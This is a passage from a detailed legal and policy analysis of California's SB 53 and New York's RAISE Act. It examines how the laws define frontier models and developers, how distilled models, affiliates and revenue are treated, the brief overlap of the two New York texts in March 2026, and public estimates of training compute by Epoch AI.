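Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, asked OpenAI's model o3-pro in 2025 how many distilled models would qualify. It estimated that probably none would at the time, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. By 2029, it predicted, about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six others, starting with Cohere, would be distilling models for more than $5 million each. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but even if it had proved right, most of the six distillers would have had to spend much more to become large developers. The clause mainly extended the duties of the largest laboratories to their smaller models.

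### Why New York adopted California's definition

Hochul did not single out the distillation clause in the reasons law firms and reporters quoted. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports her public statement that building on California's framework created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

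The complaint about specificity was fair as applied to the distillation clause, since "smaller" and "similar" could each have caused a dispute. It is less persuasive as a reason to adopt California's definition, which does not explain what makes a data set "broad" or an output "general". Uniformity is a stronger reason, because a developer that already has to apply California's test to a model can use the same calculation in New York.

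Industry pressure also played a part. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote that technology companies had lobbied aggressively and that Hochul often signs a bill only if lawmakers promise to amend it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back some stronger measures. They did not win back the distillation clause, so it disappeared when S8828 replaced the old article.

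### Eight days in March 2026

The 2025 RAISE text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, before its replacement became law. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the replacement reached the governor on 20 March. She signed it on 27 March, and its section 3 changed the original act's starting date to 1 January 2027. Going by the dates in the two texts, the first version, including its distillation clause, was therefore in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March.

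It is unclear when the repeal takes effect. The New York State Senate's text of S8828 postpones the original act immediately, but the repeal takes effect on the same date as the original act. If that date is now 1 January 2027, the old article is dormant until then and is repealed on the day it would have come back into force. One could also argue that an act already in effect cannot be postponed, in which case the date remains 19 March 2026 and the repeal and the new article have applied since Hochul signed the bill. Both readings end the distillation clause, but the first fits the legislature's evident wish for a 2027 start.

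Published accounts disagree about the date and do not resolve the overlap between the two versions. One entry in the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, records the first version as in force on 19 March. Another entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the act as entering into force that day "with grace period", but describes the duties in the replacement, which Hochul had not yet signed. Neither version of the act provides for a grace period.

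Law firms disagreed in the same way about when the act would start to apply. Alston & Bird gave the date as 19 March 2026, and Berman and Oberfield expected enforcement 90 days after signing, while DWT expected a 2027 start. The National Law Review distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the agreed amendments, but assumed that the amendments would govern by the time the law took effect. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) lists three other laws for 19 March and omits the RAISE Act, though the list may not be complete. None of these sources explains which rules applied between 19 March and Hochul's signature.

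The gap could matter only to a large developer that deployed a frontier model or had a safety incident in those eight days. New York's General Construction Law generally preserves penalties incurred before a repeal, so the attorney general might still be able to sue. A lawsuit seems very unlikely, because the governor had announced the replacement three months earlier.

### Students under the present laws

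SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text have no special rule for distillation, so a student model qualifies as a frontier model only if it meets the ordinary test. Whether it does depends on which operations count. The table uses the $6 million student and assumes that a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated five trillion tokens of the student's training data.

| What counts | Total operations | Frontier model? |
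| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's own training | 4.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| All of this and the teacher's own training | 2.08 × 10^26 | Yes |

The unsettled question of whether synthetic data counts therefore makes no difference here. Only the teacher's training can bring the student over the threshold.

The wording gives little support for counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total. Both laws add the compute for later modifications to the compute used to train "a preceding foundation model", but distillation normally leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a different set of parameters. One could argue that the student "was trained using" the teacher's compute, because the teacher's outputs would not exist without it. By the same logic, a frontier chatbot's compute would count toward any model trained on web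 pages the chatbot helped write. In New York, a developer could also point out that the legislature had a distillation clause and removed it. A developer could not make that argument in California, because SB 53 as enacted replaced no such clause.

A developer can also make a student by pruning, which means deleting part of the teacher's network and training the rest to imitate the original. The result is a cut-down copy of the teacher, so "material modifications" describes it well. If the laboratory prunes its own model, the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations should count toward the student's total and make it a frontier model. The law could therefore treat two equally capable students differently because one began with the teacher's parameters and the other with random numbers.

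The outside firm remains free of duties too. DWT notes that companies that only use other developers' models, including through purchased access, are not frontier developers under the 2026 RAISE text. A firm that distills a teacher model also trains its own model, but 4.3 × 10^24 operations are too few to make that a frontier model.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute when deciding whether a student is a frontier model. Otherwise, Curl warns, developers could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities.

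"Bypass" is too strong a word for a laboratory that trains both the teacher and the student, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. If its revenue also makes it a large frontier developer, it must publish a framework that covers the risks of using the teacher internally and send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. It avoids the duties attached to the student, including publishing a transparency report at release and reporting critical safety incidents. This is still a serious gap, because the student may be the only model the public can use.

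Counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total would close the gap but cover far too many models. If the teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, every student would exceed the threshold, including a small model fine-tuned on a thousand of the teacher's answers. A student of two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would have a total of at least 1.2 × 10^26 and become a frontier model, although neither teacher was one. New York's clause avoided both results by requiring a minimum cost, capabilities similar to the teacher's, and a teacher that itself exceeded the threshold.

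Curl acknowledges that the proposal would blur the line between models and that the teacher's compute, like that of an open base model, would be hard to trace. Even if the teacher's compute counted, an outside firm might not become a frontier developer, because it would still be unclear whether the firm itself had "used" that compute. The same doubt applies to firms that fine-tune open models.

A narrower rule could count the teacher's compute only when the same developer or an affiliate had trained both models and the student exceeded a minimum size. The developer would have all the records it needed, and the rule would cover the case that worries Curl most. It would not cover outside firms that distill a frontier model, but the 2025 RAISE text imposed no duties on most of them either.

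California would need new legislation for any such rule, because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes. New York's new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask developers to disclose which student models they distilled from each frontier model. It would find it harder to impose duties covering the student models themselves, because the New York State Senate's 2026 text applies only to frontier models.

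## Which developers are covered: starting to train, affiliates and revenue

All four texts place their duties on developers, so a model's size matters only if someone also meets the developer test. Under SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text, a person who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with high enough revenue is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

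### When a person becomes a frontier developer

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, applies to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and who has used or intends to use the required compute. A company that intends to use that much compute is therefore covered when it starts training, before it reaches 10^26 operations. If a company starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilization, the run passes the threshold after about 29 days and ends after about 58, but the company is a frontier developer from the first day.

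On a sensible reading of the definition, a company begins training a frontier model when it starts a run that will produce one if all goes to plan. The wording is awkward because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists on the first day of training. A company could therefore argue that nobody can begin training a frontier model until there is one. But then "intends to use" would have no effect, since anyone who met the test would already have used the compute.

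Buying chips, collecting data or training small test models does not count as starting to train the large model. The most natural reading is that training begins when the program first adjusts the large model's parameters. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the definition more loosely, as covering a person who "has trained, or plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough compute. A company with a plan and a full data center but no training run under way would fit the committee's description without meeting the law's definition.

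The words "has trained" have no time limit. A company that finished a frontier model in 2025 became a frontier developer when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and remains one even if it never trains another. It must publish a new transparency report only if it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it must still report critical safety incidents involving the 2025 model.

### Showing what a developer intended

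Neither SB 53 nor the 2026 RAISE text explains how to prove intent. The training program may contain good evidence, because developers commonly decide in advance how quickly the adjustments to the parameters should shrink during a run, and that schedule often depends on the total number of tokens. If the program is set to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the planned run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Chip reservations, budgets and investor presentations could confirm the plan.

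Because the count is cumulative, plans for later stages also matter. A company that pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and plans from the start to add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training. If it decides on the reinforcement learning only afterwards, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision.

A conditional plan is harder to classify. A company might pause at 8 × 10^25 operations, test the model, and continue to 1.5 × 10^26 only if the results are good. If it has reserved chips for the whole run and expects to continue, a court would probably find that it intends to continue. If continuing is one of several options, the company can more plausibly argue that it does not yet intend to.

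### Runs that stop short

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandons it at 6 × 10^25. The company was a frontier developer during the run. If it has not trained another frontier model, it probably stops being a frontier developer when it abandons the run, because it has not trained a frontier model and no longer intends to.

JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, takes the stricter view that a company that qualifies as a frontier developer for a model keeps its duties for that model even if its compute use later drops below the threshold. This is plainly right for a finished frontier model, because the cumulative compute used to train it cannot fall. But the view is doubtful for an abandoned training run, because nothing in the law indicates that having once intended to use that much compute is enough on its own to keep the duties in place.

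The dispute has little effect on the model's release, because a model at 6 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. It matters more for the protection of safety staff, because SB 53's employment provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, not just frontier models. An employee could therefore report a serious danger from the unfinished model and be protected from retaliation.

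SB 53 gives new developers no grace period, so a large frontier developer must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks when the training run begins. A company that failed to publish one might abandon the run and argue that it had never begun training a frontier model. Accepting that argument would make the duty unenforceable until a run passed 10^26 operations, which would defeat the purpose of including developers that have only begun to train.

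### Earlier and later starting points

SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, but the definition of a developer in AGORA's copy of the bill did not mention intent. A company that began training without the required safety protocol and stopped at 6 × 10^25 operations would arguably not have trained a covered model, and so would not have broken the law.

The 2025 RAISE text applied later in a model's development, since the New York State Senate's signed version covered a person who "has trained at least one frontier model". Most duties applied before deployment. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so a company needed a protocol before any internal use outside those exceptions. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

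The first print of New York's Senate bill also covered newcomers. It would have required anyone who "sets out to train" a qualifying model to publish a safety protocol before training, though the protocol could omit the testing procedures. The duty would have applied if the run would make the person a large developer when "completed as planned". That wording handled abandoned runs more clearly than SB 53 does, but the legislature removed the provision before passing the bill.

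The table compares a company's first run under each text. The company plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations and meets any cost condition.

| Text | When duties begin | If the run stops at 6 × 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Before training | Probably no breach, because there is no covered model |
| SB 53 and 2026 RAISE text | When training begins | Duties apply during the run and probably end with it |
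| First print of the RAISE bill | Before training | The company should already have published a protocol |
| 2025 RAISE text | Before deployment of the finished model | No duties |

### Duties for every frontier developer and for large ones

SB 53 gives some duties to frontier developers of any size and others only to large ones.

| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
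| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report at deployment | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Framework for catastrophic risks | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
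| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No additional duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Also make none about compliance with the framework |
| Safety staff | Do not retaliate, and tell staff their rights | Also run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

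Frontier developers of every size must produce the transparency report, as Gluck's comparison of the two states' laws notes, so its statement elsewhere that neither law applies to small developers is too broad. Small frontier developers face no civil penalties, but their employees can sue over retaliation, ask for an injunction and recover their legal fees if they win.

The 2026 RAISE text (New York State Senate, 2026) divides most duties the same way and also limits its main penalties to large frontier developers. It adds a disclosure statement that large developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. The section also requires developers to renew the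 statement at least every two years and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

### What counts toward $500 million

Whether a frontier developer is large depends on its "gross revenues" for the preceding calendar year, a term neither state defines. The term ordinarily means income before subtracting costs, so a company can exceed the $500 million limit while losing money. The test counts income from all of a company's business, including income unrelated to AI.

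Money from investors is not revenue, so a startup that raises $600 million by selling shares does not meet the test on that basis. A nonprofit laboratory that receives $600 million in gifts might meet it, because nonprofits usually report donations as revenue.

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". If an investment company controls both a small AI developer and a supermarket chain, the chain's revenue counts toward the developer's total.

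The laws do not define control either. Their definition of an affiliate closely resembles the one in federal securities rules, which treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. A court could borrow that approach. An investor with 30% of the shares and no power over management would then not be an affiliate, however rich it was, but it probably would be if a contract gave it the right to appoint most of the directors.

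It is unclear whether sales between affiliates count toward revenue. Suppose a laboratory sells $150 million of model access to its parent, which earns $400 million from outside customers. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, but consolidated accounts would show $400 million because they leave out sales within a group. The word "gross" gives some support to the higher figure, and "collectively" to the lower one. Consolidated revenue seems the better measure, because otherwise a group could count as large merely by moving money between its own companies.

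### Six developers with the same model

The table applies the tests to six developers. Each has trained and released a general-purpose model that took 2 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $281 million. Each model is available in both California and New York.

| Developer | SB 53 | 2026 RAISE text | 2025 RAISE text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $30 million in revenue | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large developer |
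| The same laboratory after a conglomerate buys it | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large developer |
| The same laboratory with a rich minority investor that lacks control | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large developer |
| Firm whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in August | Large from the following 1 January | Large from the following 1 January | Large developer |
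| Foreign company with $2 billion in revenue | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large developer |
| New York university with $3 billion in revenue, doing academic research | Probably a large frontier developer | Exempt | Exempt |

The laboratory's status probably changes on the day the conglomerate takes control of it. The words "together with its affiliates" most naturally refer to a developer's present affiliates, and the laboratory's affiliates now include companies that had more than $500 million in revenue last year. One could argue instead that only revenue earned while the companies were affiliates counts, which would delay the change until the following January.

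If the conglomerate sells the laboratory, the conglomerate's revenue no longer counts toward the laboratory's total, and the laboratory may immediately stop being a large frontier developer. Owning a frontier developer does not make the conglomerate one, because only the definition of a large frontier developer mentions affiliates.

The delay can matter for the firm that passes $500 million in August. Suppose it had $200 million in revenue in 2026 and has $900 million in 2027. It can release frontier models throughout 2027 without a published framework, but must have one on 1 January 2028, perhaps before it has finished its 2027 accounts. Companies often advertise annualized revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, but the test does not use that figure.

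If two sister companies split the training of one model, New York has a firmer basis than California for treating them as a single frontier developer, because New York's law defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

### New York's spending test and sales of models

The 2025 RAISE text covered a developer only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, regardless of its revenue. This requirement made no difference for most developers, because a model that was not a distilled copy already had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model.

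When New York dropped this test, it changed which developers count as large. The $3 billion laboratory was a large developer under the 2025 text because of its training run, but its revenue is too low for the heavier duties under the 2026 text. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that trained a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $93 million, would have been outside the 2025 text but would be a large frontier developer under the 2026 text.

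The old test also counted a developer's past spending permanently, whereas revenue counts for only one year. A company whose sales collapse can therefore stop qualifying as a large developer while its models are still in use.

The 2025 text also treated anyone who bought all intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, as the large developer responsible for that model. The seller had to keep none of those rights, so a seller that kept a license to use the model would have remained responsible for it. Releasing a model's parameters under an open license would not normally have transferred responsibility either, because the developer would still own the rights.

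SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text have no such rule, so buying a company can have a different result from buying its model. If a conglomerate buys the whole laboratory, the laboratory remains the frontier developer. If it buys only the finished model, it does not become a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model. The laboratory must publish a transparency report if the sale is the first time it makes the model available to a third party. But the laboratory could argue that it need not report later incidents, because the model is no longer one of "its frontier models". New York requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, which informs the state but does not make the buyer responsible.

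### Exemptions and territorial reach

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. A university that sold access to its model would have difficulty claiming the exemption for those sales, and the exemption would not cover a company working with the university. The 2026 text also exempts the Empire AI consortium and does not limit that exemption to research.

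The two RAISE texts exempt different universities. The 2025 text exempted accredited institutions anywhere, but the 2026 text refers to those "in New York state". A California university that released a frontier model to users in New York would therefore appear to be covered, while a New York university doing the same research would not. Gluck's comparison omits the New York limit.

SB 53 has no academic exemption. A private research university with a hospital could easily exceed $500 million in revenue and become a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. It is less certain whether the law covers public universities, because courts sometimes hesitate to read "person" as including the state. New York avoids most of that uncertainty by limiting "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies. The issue has mattered little in practice so far. The Assembly committee noted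 that universities lack the computing power for research on the scale of the large developers, and the University of California supported SB 53.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The 2026 RAISE text has no equivalent clause.

Like the 2025 text, the New York law applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. This limit depends on the model's connection with New York, not on where the developer has its headquarters. A Paris company's chatbot would qualify if the company offered it to New Yorkers. An open model that the company released only in Europe might also qualify if someone in New York downloaded and ran it, because the model would then be operating partly in the state. A model that a California company trained and used entirely outside New York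 would not qualify.

SB 53 has no territorial clause. Gluck notes that it is not limited to developers based in California and that Newsom presented it as a model for other places. But California courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intends otherwise. California could more easily apply the law to a foreign developer that offers its model to Californians than to one with no users, staff or computers there.

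### The dispute over revenue

California's lawmakers added a revenue test to protect small companies. In July 2025, when the threshold was $100 million, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the test would avoid overburdening smaller startups. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

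Anthropic's argument fits the compute threshold better than the revenue test. SB 53 usually doesn't cover a company that hasn't trained a powerful model, whatever its revenue. The revenue test helps only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 53's findings have the same weakness. They refer to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares small companies at the frontier.

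*More on SB 53*, the newsletter post, offers a better defense, although its author opposed the bill. Compliance programs are expensive, so exempting small firms could keep the law from protecting established companies against new competitors. How much this matters depends on how the cost of compliance compares with the cost of training. For a company that has spent $140 million on compute, writing and following a framework may add little to its costs, but outside evaluations and specialist staff could cost much more.

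The post mainly objects that a model is not safer just because a small company trained it. It also objects to counting revenue from unrelated businesses, noting that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. That number greatly overstates the law's reach, because a retailer with no frontier model has no duties under it. The post predicts that nearly all such companies will license models from others.

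It also warns that sharp limits can discourage growth and that large buyers might pay small, exempt firms to do regulated work. Such outsourcing would be hard to sustain here. If a small laboratory charged $281 million to cover the compute for each 2 × 10^26 model, two contracts in one year would bring in $562 million, and it would count as large the next year.

Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) argued in a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned that tests based on a company's general characteristics could miss important small developers and include established firms that were only experimenting with AI.

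The groups overstated the revenue test when they described the bill as applying only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, since frontier developers with less revenue also have duties. DeepSeek, their example, has an R1 model that is too small to be a frontier model whatever the company's revenue, so it does not show a fault in the revenue test.

The objection is strongest for the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and little revenue. It can afford a framework, and its model could be as dangerous as a large company's, yet SB 53 requires neither a framework nor a summary of its risk assessments. A test based on spending, like the one New York dropped, would include this laboratory and leave out companies that merely have large unrelated businesses. But regulators would again have to estimate the price of computing, whereas most companies already calculate their revenue.

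## Which models and developers exceed 10^26 operations

The public evidence of exceeding 10^26 operations is strongest for xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX bought in 2026. By outside estimates, its models Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have very probably passed 10^26 too. Estimates for the leading Chinese developers are all below 10^26, but the most recent estimate is for a model released in January 2026.

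Developers seldom publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders can rarely be certain which models exceed 10^26. Few companies have publicly disclosed exceeding the threshold, according to JD Supra. Most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for estimating training compute. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers the standard formula. Meta, for example, announced that Llama 4 Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold.

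If those figures are secret, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, typically assuming 30% to 50% utilization for large runs. It can get both numbers from news reports, satellite images and executives' remarks.

As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that a given score would normally require. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it withheld the known figures one at a time and found that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the individual models it lists was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method put at 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method tends to overestimate the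 compute of efficiently trained models because they score better than their compute would suggest.

Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because these models also improve their scores by doing more computing when they answer. As a result, several leading models of 2025, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

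Epoch AI's counting rules mostly match the plain wording of the laws. Epoch counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, and doesn't adjust for numerical precision. But it records fine-tuning compute separately from a model's main compute figure, while SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text add the two together. A model listed slightly below 10^26 operations in Epoch's database could therefore be a frontier model under either law.

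The database gives each estimate one of three confidence levels. Each level has a margin of error that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The table shows how far an estimate must be from 10^26 operations for its whole margin to fall above or below that threshold.

| Confidence level | Margin | Clearly above 10^26 if the estimate exceeds | Clearly below 10^26 if the estimate is under |
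| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about five times the threshold, so only an estimate in the top class can currently put a model clearly over it.

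### A worked estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size, data or compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, with both ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

With 65,000 chips running for 120 days at 40% of the H100's peak speed, the calculation is:

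65,000 × (120 × 86,400 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

The table repeats it for the two ends of the range and for other levels of utilization.

| Chips and duration | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 for 90 days | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 65,000 for 120 days | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
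| 100,000 for 165 days | 4.2 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |

Only one of the nine results is below the threshold, and it requires a small cluster, a short run and poor utilization combined. In its mid-2025 list, however, Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 operations and describes that figure as low-precision. Given the average error of the test-score method, the figure could range from about 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so both estimates could be roughly right.

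The hardware estimate deserves more weight. Epoch AI based its later estimate of GPT-4.5's cost on hardware rather than operations because it knew more about the cluster. It also expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which it put at around $500 million. That would be hard to reconcile with a run of 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $90 million at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour.

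### The developers

The table gives the best public evidence for each developer. "Estimated" figures are Epoch AI's, except the higher figure for GPT-4.5, which comes from the calculation above. "Calculated" figures apply the standard formula to the parameter and token counts that the developer disclosed. The revenue column shows whether the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in 2025, because revenue in that year determines which frontier developers count as large in 2026.

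| Developer | Best public evidence on compute | Revenue above $500 million? | Likely status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Estimated: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| OpenAI | Estimated: GPT-4.5 at about 2.7 × 10^26 from hardware, 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Estimated: Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, marked speculative | Yes | Large frontier developer |
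| Google | Unknown: Gemini 2.5 Pro probably above 10^25, but no figure | Yes | Very probably a large frontier developer |
| Meta | Calculated: Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25; later models unknown | Yes | Probably a large frontier developer |
| ByteDance | Estimated: Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25; later models unknown | Yes | Outside on this figure |
| Alibaba | Estimated: Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10^24; later models unknown | Yes | Outside on this figure |
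| Z.ai | Estimated: GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25; later models unknown | Probably not | Outside on this figure |
| Moonshot | Calculated: Kimi K2.5 at 5.9 × 10^24; later models unknown | Unclear | Outside on this figure |
| DeepSeek | Calculated: DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24; later models unknown | Unclear | Outside on this figure |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |

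The case that Google and Meta exceed 10^26 operations is based on their computing power, as is part of the case for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, over four times as many as a year earlier. A tenth of them, at 40% utilization, could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s and could perform as many operations in just over four days at the same utilization.

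A developer needs only one training run above the threshold, at any time, to become a frontier developer. A company with enough chips for such a run may use them for other work, such as answering customers or running experiments, but each of the large American laboratories very likely did at least one run that large in 2026. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

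DeepSeek and Moonshot were far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about a thirtieth of the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens over two rounds of pre-training, which puts it at about a seventeenth. Z.ai and ByteDance were closer. A newer model would cross the threshold with about three times the compute of Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, or four times that of ByteDance's Doubao-pro.

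An American company such as Airbnb would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B for customer service. Even if Airbnb had to count all the operations Alibaba used to train the model, the total would be about 8% of the threshold. Curl's worry about Airbnb applies only to a Qwen model trained with far more operations.

Well-funded laboratories with little revenue are the hardest developers to classify. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, and Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion that summer. Either could afford the roughly $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations costs on rented H100s. If one of them completed such a run and did not release the model, it would be a frontier developer with no duty to publish a framework or a transparency report, and the public might never find out about the run.

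### What companies' own documents reveal

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Only large frontier developers have to publish one, so this is good evidence that Anthropic considers itself a large frontier developer, and therefore that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Other safety frameworks are weaker evidence that a company has trained a frontier model, because a company can publish one without having done so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published voluntary frameworks before SB 53 became law, some because they had promised governments they would.

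The same caution applies to system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that laboratories publish with new models. A model's system card shows that it is a frontier model only if the card identifies it as one or gives its training compute. SB 53 allows a developer to put its transparency report in a system card, but laboratories published these cards for years before any law required them.

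### Models near the threshold and capable models below it

It is often easier to tell whether a company is a frontier developer than whether a particular model is a frontier model. The requirement to publish a transparency report for a new model depends on whether that model is a frontier model.

Claude Opus 4 may have exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI suggests that its training took 1.5 × 10^26 but thinks anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 is probable. It bases this on comparisons with other models. Opus 4 is larger than Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25, and may be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. If the original training run took 8 × 10^25, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning equal to a quarter of that would bring the total to the threshold, and any later version built on the same parameters would start from the higher total. If the original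 run took 5 × 10^25, Anthropic would have to use as much compute again to reach the threshold.

Whether GPT-5 exceeded 10^26 operations is uncertain for a different reason. It probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, but if GPT-4.5 took 2.7 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 could have taken 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^25. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so this matters mainly for later versions built on it.

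Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations to train, and then gave it an unusually large amount of further training. Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to this later training. If that percentage refers to operations, the total is about 3.9 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold whether or not Cursor has to count Moonshot's share.

Many of the best models of recent years used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so three times that is 6.3 × 10^25.

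Models trained with well over 10^26 operations were also not reliably more capable than models from the same year trained with close to 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements in training methods.

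### Registration in New York

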